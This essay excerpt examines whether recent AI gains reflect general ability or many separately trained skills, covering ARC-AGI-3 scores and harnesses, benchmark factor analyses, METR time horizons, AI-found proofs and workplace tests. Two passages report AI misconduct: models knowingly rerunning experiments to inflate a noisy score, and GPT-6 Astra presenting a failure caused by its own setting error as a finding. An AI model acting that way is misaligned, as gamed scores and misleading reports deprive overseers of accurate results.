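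In three simulated tasks, planning success was much more closely related to how clearly real transitions revealed the action than to prediction error. When two models' success rates differed by more than five percentage points, the researchers' measures identified the better model almost 99% of the time. For LeCun's program, this means that lower prediction error is not enough to ensure successful planning, although Zholus and colleagues found prediction error and planning success closely linked within their own family of models.

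### Self-driving cars

Driving is the one physical skill in which AI systems have a long public record. In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). On November 11, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt and nothing collided, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

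A fleet can have a low crash rate and still mishandle rare situations, because the rate is an average over the roads the fleet drives, and common situations dominate that average. Suppose a car meets a confusing road closure once in a million miles and mishandles every one, but only one mistake in 20 injures anybody. That adds one injury crash per 20 million miles, which would hardly change the average.

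LeCun's example of the teenager shows how quickly skill grows in the first hours of practice, while Waymo's record shows how good a system becomes after enormous amounts of practice. A slow learner can end up much safer than a fast one, and newly licensed teenagers, although they learn quickly, crash far more often per mile than experienced adults. The speed of learning matters more for the transfer argument, even though a passenger choosing a ride has more reason to care about the safety record.

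Waymo's success is therefore good evidence for training coverage, or practice on each kind of task, but weaker evidence for far transfer. LeCun argues that the most capable driverless cars depend on extensive deliberate engineering, including hand-built world models, and not on copying human drivers from vast amounts of data. Even if he is right, the cars could still transfer what they know from one city to another. Researchers could test this by counting how many local miles a fleet needs in a new city before it drives as safely there as in its old ones, and comparing that with how many an identical fleet without the earlier experience needs to reach the same level of safety.

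## Can current systems work out an unfamiliar task on the spot?

The fewer miles a driverless fleet needs in a new city, the more efficiently it learns. François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as this kind of efficiency. Chollet also designed puzzles to test for it. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, gives a system games to play without telling it the rules or the goal. In March 2026 leading models scored less than 1% on it, and in November one of them scored 100%.

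### Chollet's definition of intelligence

A developer can buy skill with enough training data or program the solution in, so Chollet's measure compares the skill a system reaches with what it needed to get there. Leaving out the parts that average over different courses of training, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

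- Skill is the level of performance the system reaches on the task.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contained before it began learning the task.
- Experience is the share it picks up from practice. Only new and relevant information counts, so seeing the same example ten times adds no more than seeing it once.
- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the practice cases leave open.

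Chollet defines these shares by the length of the shortest computer program that solves the problem. If the shortest complete solution to a task has 100 lines, and someone who already has the shortest program for the practice cases must write 60 more lines to get it, the generalization difficulty is 0.6. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on this task, both with priors of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.1 and the other 0.5. The first scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 3 times the skill, and the second scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1 times.

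If a developer trains a system on the test cases, the generalization difficulty is zero, so the task adds nothing to the total, however high the system scores. Under this definition, scores that come from training coverage therefore count for almost nothing.

Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Chollet uses the formula as a guide to designing tests. A good test should require little prior knowledge, allow little practice and set problems that the practice hasn't already taught the system to solve.

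### What an ARC puzzle looks like

Each of the original puzzles shows a few pairs of small colored grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as a grasp of objects, counting and simple geometry.

Suppose a made-up puzzle gives three example pairs of grids. In each pair, the first grid has three colored shapes on a black background, and the second has only one of them. In the first pair, the remaining shape is red, on the left, and covers seven squares. In the second, it is green, also on the left, and covers nine. In the third, it is blue, on the right, and covers six. The shapes that disappear each cover five squares or fewer.

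"Keep the red shape" fails on the second pair, and "keep the shape on the left" fails on the third. "Keep the largest shape" fits all three, but so does "keep every shape with more than five squares". These two rules give different answers if the new grid contains one shape of twelve squares and another of eight. Most people would keep only the larger one. The examples fit both answers, so the puzzle also tests whether the solver favors the same rules as the people who wrote it.

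### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

On the first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, the best language model scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early model trained to reason at length, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. Chollet wrote that everyone would have to update their intuitions about AI.

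OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, explains in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that the scores come from 100 other puzzles, which it does not publish. Training on the public puzzles could still have taught o3 the format and the common kinds of rules.

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder puzzles. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The claim that people can solve 100% of the puzzles therefore applies to the group, not to each person. ARC Prize (2025) reported that by December 2025 the best commercial model had reached 37.6%, and the best system that repeatedly checked and revised a model's answers had reached 54%. The technical report concluded that AI reasoning still depended on how well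 a model's knowledge covered the subject, and warned of new ways for test material to contaminate training.

AI systems later scored highly on ARC-AGI-2 too. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Entries in the foundation's annual competition must run offline on limited hardware, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the winning score there rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

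### Games without instructions

Both sets of puzzles give the solver examples, but in ARC-AGI-3 it has to produce its own. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes handmade, turn-based games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and chooses an action, and the grid changes. The player has to work out from these changes what each control does and what counts as winning.

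Each game has several levels. Later levels reuse the mechanics of earlier ones and add new objects or constraints, so understanding the first level helps a player with the second. A player who fails restarts the current level. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that discover how unknown environments work, the benchmark has 25 public games with 183 levels, 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and 55 private games for the competition.

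The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a baseline from people playing for the first time. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that takes 40 actions on a level where the human baseline is 20 scores 25% for that level, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels carry more weight. In a game with three levels weighted 1, 2 and 3, an agent that matches the baseline on the first two but never finishes the third scores (1 + 2) / 6 = 50%. If it had taken twice as many actions as the baseline on the second level, it would score (1 + 2 × 0.25) / 6 = 25%. *VISTA* (2026) explains that a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so faster play on early levels can't make up for unfinished ones.

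These rules make low scores easy to misread. An agent that finished every level of every game but took 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline would score only about 8%. People also score less than the slogan "Humans score 100%" suggests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

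Counting actions is a practical substitute for Chollet's experience term, since each action gives the player one more observation of the game. The count leaves out the player's prior knowledge, thinking time and computing power.

### The scores

Leading systems scored 0.26% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out on March 25. ARC Prize has since tested some models in two setups. Its standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The other setup uses software from the model's developer that preserves more of the model's earlier work.

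| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Developer's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Leading systems, March | 0.26% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on September 3, reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Faisal's report on the results the foundation announced on December 4 gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and the standard score for Fable 5.2. The foundation's results page confirms the 100% score. It also lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% but doesn't name the harness. The harness was almost certainly Anthropic's own, since Fable 5.2's standard score is much lower.

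Many other models still do badly. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in November but 2.6% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had one of the best scores on the puzzles but scored 7.8% on the games. Evidently, a system that can find a rule in prepared examples can't always find one by experimenting, even though both tests rest on the same core knowledge. Skeptics could cite this as evidence of weak transfer between two quite similar tasks, although part of Sol's low score had another cause.

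### Why did the harness matter so much?

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could hardly play simple games. When they read its attempts, they found two features of the standard harness that were hurting its performance.

After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or deductions behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model lost its record of the early experiments it had used to work out the controls.

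OpenAI replaced these features with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The new score was still below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, so memory explained a good part of the weakness but not all of it.

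Vision may explain some of the rest. *DiG-bench* (2026) tried to separate rule-finding from perception by rewriting the logic of five public games as short strings of text. The text versions matched the original games only approximately, because some of the puzzles are spatial.

With Astra, the harness made an even larger difference in points. Under the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at the medium reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. Under OpenAI's harness, it scored above 98% at every setting from medium to maximum. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that it scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so the benefit probably came mostly from a fuller record of the game.

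### Does the higher score belong to the model?

Constantin's headline credits the harness for Astra's score. The article is right that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol was unfair, because the two models used different harnesses. But OpenAI's harness contains no knowledge of the games, and it helped Sol much less. A forum discussion titled *GPT-6 Astra* quotes an estimate from OpenAI that Sol would have scored about 30% with the same harness. On that estimate, the model made a larger difference than the harness. Replacing Sol with Astra adds about 70 points under OpenAI's harness and 55 under the standard one, while switching Astra from the standard harness to OpenAI's adds 37.

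It is also reasonable to let a model keep its records, because its weights don't change during a game and anything it learns about the game has to be in the conversation or its notes. Deleting these would remove the learning that ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure. Human testers are likewise allowed to use what they remember from earlier moves.

The standard harness is still useful because it treats all developers alike and leaves the model to decide what to write down, as an employee must when handing a job to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on this harness, although GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher on OpenAI's. OpenAI's harness preserves the model's reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read, so they can't check exactly what the model carried from one move to the next. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses.

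The higher score is more relevant to the transfer argument, because the argument's second premise is about what current AI systems can do, and companies sell their models together with software of this kind. A skeptic who insisted on the standard score would still have to explain how it rose from 0.26% to 81.2% in eight months.

Open models have also improved when they keep better records. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which an open model tests its guesses about a game with short series of actions. The model saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files that remain available when the conversation grows too long. The system scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard, running offline on a single graphics card without changing any weights in response to the test games. Frieder found no single component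 that accounted for the result.

### Writing down the rules of a new game

ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, which used logical rules to describe how each game worked. It also invented a shorthand to track the current state. In one game, a line of its notes recorded the level, the direction a central hub pointed and the lengths of several moving parts. Other notes matched each operation to the control that performed it.

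Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that the model translated games into algebra, worked out equations for reflections, and completed five games that no model had solved before.

Rules in this form help a player use fewer actions. Suppose a door opens only when two blocks stand on matching tiles. A player who has written this down can plan the whole route, while one who remembers only which moves went well last time has to experiment again when the next level moves the tiles. Notes can be wrong, and a model may not act on them, but Astra's low action counts suggest that its rules usually predicted what would happen.

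Astra could state a rule, test it and correct it within a single game. By contrast, the network trained on planetary orbits did not apply Newton's law. It was small and could not write out its working.

Even Gary Marcus accepted much of this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the system impressive and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic world models, which he had spent nearly a decade urging researchers to use. He mainly questioned how robust the ability is, and he predicted many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

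Marcus also complained that outsiders know little about how Astra works, which makes it harder to judge the third premise, that more training of the present kind will not produce far transfer. If Astra learned to write such rules through more pretraining and reinforcement learning, its results count against the third premise as well as the second. If OpenAI instead added a new kind of component, skeptics can say they were right about the old method.

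### How strong is the evidence against the second premise?

A system that learns a new game in fewer moves than most people do seems to have at least some ability to deal with novelty. Whether it shows far transfer is less certain, because that depends on where the ability came from, which can't be determined from its score. Astra may have learned to experiment systematically by debugging programs and solving mathematics problems, which would be useful far transfer because those tasks have little surface content in common with moving blocks around a grid. Or its developers may have trained it on thousands of games much like these, in which case the transfer was near.

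Chollet had raised the second possibility in a February 2026 post, quoted in a Hacker News exchange with intenex. He wrote that models did very poorly with a minimal harness but that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted the new test directly, as they had with ARC-AGI-2. He expected models to master it in about a year. They took about seven months, which fits either heavy targeting or faster general progress than he had expected.

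Some evidence suggests that targeting does not fully explain the results. The semi-private games have their own handmade rules, so a system could not have learned the answers by practicing on other games. OpenAI also reports that, before Astra existed, GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ends. But the game is a sequel, and many people had written about the original.

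A developer could settle much of the question by testing a second version of the model trained without puzzles or games. Without that comparison, researchers can't use Chollet's formula to tell the two explanations apart either. Practice on similar games lowers the generalization difficulty and increases the experience the system brings to the test, so the same 99.9% score could correspond to a high or a modest value for intelligence. People have also played games before they take the test.

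The games are also small and tidy, which limits what they can show. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* defends them as the "lowest common denominator across novelty, ambiguity, planning, and adaptation", and argues that real tasks make the same demands. That is good reason to expect a system that fails at the games to struggle elsewhere, but weaker reason to expect one that passes to succeed, because real tasks make other demands too. In its post on Astra, ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed goals and that the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

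That regularity makes learning much easier. If a control either always works or never does, a single trial can be enough to find out which. It takes roughly 40 trials to tell with reasonable confidence whether an action works 70% of the time or 50%, and a robot reaching for a wet plate constantly faces this kind of uncertainty. The games test whether a system can discover exact rules, and language models that write code and proofs may be particularly good at that.

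Astra is also efficient only in the number of actions it takes. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize's figures imply that a human tester spent about ten minutes on a game, which would cost $5 at a wage of $30 an hour. Chollet's formula doesn't include the cost of computation, so the expense doesn't count against Astra under his definition, but it matters to anyone who wants to use such a system for unfamiliar work.

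Finally, the model doesn't carry what it learns from one game to the next, because each set of notes belongs to one game and the model's weights don't change. This doesn't weaken the evidence that it can work out a new task on the spot, but it leaves open whether a general intelligence also needs continual learning.

The results again refute the strong form of the second premise, this time with leading commercial models. They also count against the weaker claim that current systems transfer less than people do, because the best models needed fewer moves than people in games that were unfamiliar to both. Skeptics can still defend the weaker claim for messier tasks.

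### What does Chollet say now?

Chollet has become somewhat more optimistic about AGI. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after Astra's release he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI.

Chollet has not said that AGI has arrived. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither defined the term, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In its post on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, the foundation calls the model "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says it is not claiming that the model is AGI. It had said from the start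 that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI.

ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it aims to release in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, the new test will focus on invention, with tasks that require a system to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. It may be harder to grade than the games, because a game's designers know in advance what counts as winning.

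## Do recent gains show general ability or many separately trained skills?

Many optimists base their case less on unfamiliar games than on the range of tasks a single model can now do. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model filling out online forms, updating customer records, analyzing scientific data, building websites and testing software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a similar range, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says it also solved two open problems in theoretical physics. These optimists infer that a model this broad must have some general ability that it applies in every field.

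The rival explanation is that the gains come from developers collecting data and building training tasks for one field after another. They do a lot of this. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes how researchers notice that a new test has come within reach of current techniques and then work on it directly. Specialist companies also make tasks to order. The research firm SemiAnalysis worked with 14 such companies to build GDPx, a test with 206 tasks in 11 fields from chip design to law (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

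Testing a model in a field it wasn't trained on could help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a developer raises its model's scores in mathematics and programming by 30 points each, but has never built a training task about estimating the age of antique clocks. If one general ability explains all the scores, the model should improve on clocks too, perhaps by a similar amount. If the skills are separate, its clock score should stay flat until somebody builds training tasks for it, and then jump. A smaller gain, such as ten points, would suggest partial transfer. Controlled training experiments on smaller models have found partial transfer between written subjects, so the same is probably true of leading models, but outsiders can't easily run the clock test because they don't know what those models were trained on.

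### How one factor can explain many scores

Researchers have looked for an answer in benchmark scores, which are public. The method comes from psychology. Early in the twentieth century Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying factor, g, to explain it. This table applies the idea to four invented models:

| Model | Hidden factor | Mathematics | Programming | Law |
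|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| B | 2 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| C | 3 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| D | 4 | 80 | 70 | 70 |

Each model's mathematics score is 20 times its factor, its programming score is 10 plus 15 times the factor, and its law score is 30 plus 10 times the factor. One number per model is therefore enough to calculate all 12 scores, and the scores in any two subjects correlate perfectly across models.

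The table doesn't show what the factor is. It could be a reasoning ability that the models use in all three subjects, or it could be money. Suppose each unit stands for $100 million of training budget, which the developer divides equally between three separate collections of data. Model D would then do well in all three subjects because its developer spent heavily on each, and deleting its law data would leave its mathematics score at 80.

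A correlation between skills across models doesn't prove that learning one skill improves another within a single model. Rich countries tend to have both better roads and better hospitals, but paving roads doesn't make the hospitals better.

### What Epoch AI found in real scores

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly different benchmarks rank AI models. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Models' ranks on a programming test therefore predict their ranks in another field nearly as well as they predict their ranks on a second programming test.

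Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also found strong positive correlations across 14 benchmarks, but its 39 models dated from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years nearly everything about the models improved, including their size and training data, and developers' budgets grew. A fairer test would compare models released within the same few months.

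Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains. The first sum, or component, accounted for about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a science exam, and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. A model that ranks high on this component therefore tends to do well on all the benchmarks.

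The second component was much smaller than the first and barely larger than components in random data of the same shape. It gave positive weights to tests of doing simulated office work, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to tests of video understanding, visual physics puzzles and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the component is called "Claudiness".

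Epoch AI calls a world with one underlying ability "deep" and one with many separately trained abilities "contingent". It takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on making its models good software agents and they were not exceptional at advanced mathematics without a separate effort. The analysis does not support a much stronger conclusion. Many test scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar cases, which may have made the data look tidier than they were. Earlier studies also disagreed on the number of factors. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling), while David Ilić found one.

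The difference between the two companies' models has lasted, though. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's combined index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics alone but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering. In November, Kan and colleagues found the same weakness in its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first on GDPx overall but did badly at software engineering.

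Reversals like this are more informative than one model's mixed results. A single ability can explain why a model passes easy tests and fails hard ones, but it can't by itself explain why Astra and Fable change places between mathematics and programming. If one ability determined every score, the better model would be better at everything. The gaps are only a few points and the two models are otherwise close, which suggests a large common factor with some separately trained skill on top. That common factor may still be the money spent on each model rather than general ability.

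### Time horizons in different domains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them by how long the tasks they can complete take people. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a professional two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted that horizons on software and research tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and examined whether the trend held in other domains.

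A preliminary version of that comparison found roughly similar horizons for software, mathematics contests, science questions and video understanding. The horizon for operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking was about one-hundredth as long. At that ratio, a model that could handle a 90-minute programming task would have been about as reliable on a point-and-click task that takes a person less than a minute.

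As of 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still reports similar exponential growth in other domains but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. A range of three orders of magnitude would stretch from a one-minute task to one that takes nearly 17 hours.

The figures for single models are rough. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, and the uncertainty grows as models get closer to completing the hardest tasks in the test. The comparison is also with a person who lacks context on the job, such as a new hire or a contractor. Still, an uncertainty of a factor of four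 is too small to explain a difference of a factor of 100.

Parallel growth with unequal levels fits both explanations. A single improving ability could raise every horizon at the same rate, but so could developers increasing their spending on every field at once. The unequal levels may also reflect human speed as much as model ability. A person can find a button on a cluttered screen in a second, so the task counts as short even if it is hard for a machine, but a contest problem that takes a person an hour may need fairly little computation.

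AI systems are no longer as weak at using computers. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, in simulations that allowed about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% with about 75 minutes. A skeptic could explain the improvement by saying that developers noticed the weakness and trained for it, while an optimist could attribute it to a better general model.

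### The mathematical results of 2026

Open problems in mathematics provide the best case for generality, because their solutions can't be in the training data.

3-SAT is the logic problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods reduce the exponent, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis it must always grow in proportion to n, so that doubling the number of variables roughly squares the running time. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a proof checked in Lean, and human researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found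 the central algorithm without human input.

This result is in one way stronger evidence than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Most mathematicians already expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so the AI confirmed what its training data would have suggested. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a working assumption behind many published results about the difficulty of other problems, so a model that only reproduced the consensus in its training data would have leaned toward the wrong answer.

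A third result comes from mathematical physics, where OpenAI's AI produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics physicists use to describe forces such as the one that binds quarks together. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reported that physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the Lean version, but that the company had not yet released the 1,147-page written proof.

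Number theory, computational complexity and quantum physics are far apart for mathematical subjects, and no developer could have trained a model on the finished solution to any of these problems. The models must have combined what they knew in new ways. This rules out the simplest form of the rival explanation, that training only makes models memorize a very large number of answers.

An AI model's new proof could still reflect a separately trained skill if developers trained the model very heavily on proving things. Any theorem whose proof a program can check can serve as a training exercise, whatever its subject, and techniques such as splitting a problem into lemmas or looking for a counterexample work throughout mathematics. A model trained this way could find an entirely new proof even though the kind of task is familiar. That would be remarkable, but it wouldn't show ability in unrelated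 domains.

### How much do proofs tell us about fields without a checker?

Lean gives an AI system two advantages that most work lacks. During training, it supplies a reliable reward for reinforcement learning. During use, it lets the system try many times and keep only what works. Suppose each independent attempt at a difficult lemma succeeds 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is

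1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

and Lean identifies which one it was. A manager who asked the same model for 500 plans to rescue a failing business, with the same rate of success, would receive about five good plans among 495 bad ones and have no program to find them.

Checking also stops errors from accumulating. If a system gets 99.9% of its steps right and has no checker, a 1,000-step argument will be entirely correct only 37% of the time, and a proof of 17 million lines will have almost no chance of being correct. A checker lets the system fix each mistake before building on it.

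Skeptics can reasonably say that judging models by their proofs overstates what they can do in law, management or policy. But a checker such as Lean can confirm only that a lemma is true, not that it will be useful, and a system that proposed true statements at random would never reach the Riemann hypothesis. Claude or Alpöge had to judge which lines of attack were promising long before a finished proof could show whether they had judged well. To the extent that Claude made those choices, it showed a kind of judgment that research in other fields also needs.

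There is little direct evidence on how much of that judgment carries over, and it is mixed. In *Where and What to Reward?*, practice on checkable problems improved open-ended conversation much less than practice on open-ended conversation improved performance on checkable problems. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of AI research ability have the same limitation, because they set narrow tasks with easily verified results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

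### Inventing a training method

Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports an October 2026 experiment that tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. Attempts at this task can be scored, but checking them is slow, expensive and noisy. The published technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper describing it. Each model received 3,000 GPU hours and a strong existing method to beat, and neither had internet access. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

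According to Owen and Bye's (2026) summary of the report, Sol's result would be 35% on a generous reading. The lower figure compares the methods after similar amounts of time, because Sol's technique slowed training considerably, and it excludes improvements that came from rerunning nearly identical experiments. Random variation makes one run in a batch look better than the rest even if the method does nothing. Both models wrote in their working that these reruns would inflate their scores, and did them anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

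Submitting a false theorem to Lean many times won't get it accepted, but repeated submissions can improve a noisy score by chance. The failure therefore supports the view that the models' mathematical success depends partly on checking that is exact and takes little effort. It is less clearly a failure of far transfer, because the models' developers know machine learning better than any other field, and the training data must have contained a great deal about it. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably been trained on the paper and still didn't match its results, so a lack of original ideas can't be the whole explanation.

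Two attempts at one target method are also a small sample. Human researchers try many ideas that fail, and the published technique is one of the few that worked. Owen and Bye did not report how often a human team with the same budget and no internet would have invented something as good.

### Models at Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI has also tested models on the work its own staff do, such as designing graphics, analyzing data and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the full standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's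 level at analyzing a data center.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In October, Astra set the answer length limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where a staff designer had made a simple one. In the later round, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

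The statement that no model met the standard on any task needs some care, because Epoch AI removes tasks that models can do. It dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops its easiest tasks this way will keep showing failure for longer than a test of the whole job would.

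The standard is also all or nothing, so moderate improvements on individual requirements could take a model from completing almost no tasks to completing many. If a task had 20 independent requirements and a model met each 82% of the time, it would meet all 20 in only 2% of attempts. At 97% per requirement, it would meet all 20 in 54% of attempts. Real requirements aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

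The 17-point gap between the two leading models may matter more to the dispute about generality than the standard they both missed. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's combined index. If the index measured one ability that governed all mental work, they should have been about equally good employees. Some of the gap could be chance, because there were so few tasks and people graded them by hand, but it is large enough to suggest that real work requires skills the benchmarks don't measure.

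### OpenAI's own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the abilities of agents used inside the company as a "jagged frontier". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), by Google DeepMind's Morris, Altman and colleagues, uses "jagged" for models that perform like experts on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. OpenAI estimates that, from August to mid-October and without human help, its agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of assignments to write code for running and serving models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

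Both kinds of assignment are software work at the company that built the agents, and software is probably the field with the most training tasks. The agents evidently succeed at very different rates within a broad category such as "programming". But the difference could reflect the difficulty of the assignments. Watching a training run for trouble may take less skill than rewriting the code that serves a model to millions of users, and a new human employee might show a similar gap. Readers can't tell uneven ability from uneven difficulty unless OpenAI publishes how often people succeed at the same assignments.

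The changes over time are easier to interpret as progress than as transfer. Between March and October, the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. If researchers had learned to avoid tasks the agents did badly, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not changed.

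### Fields with less training behind them

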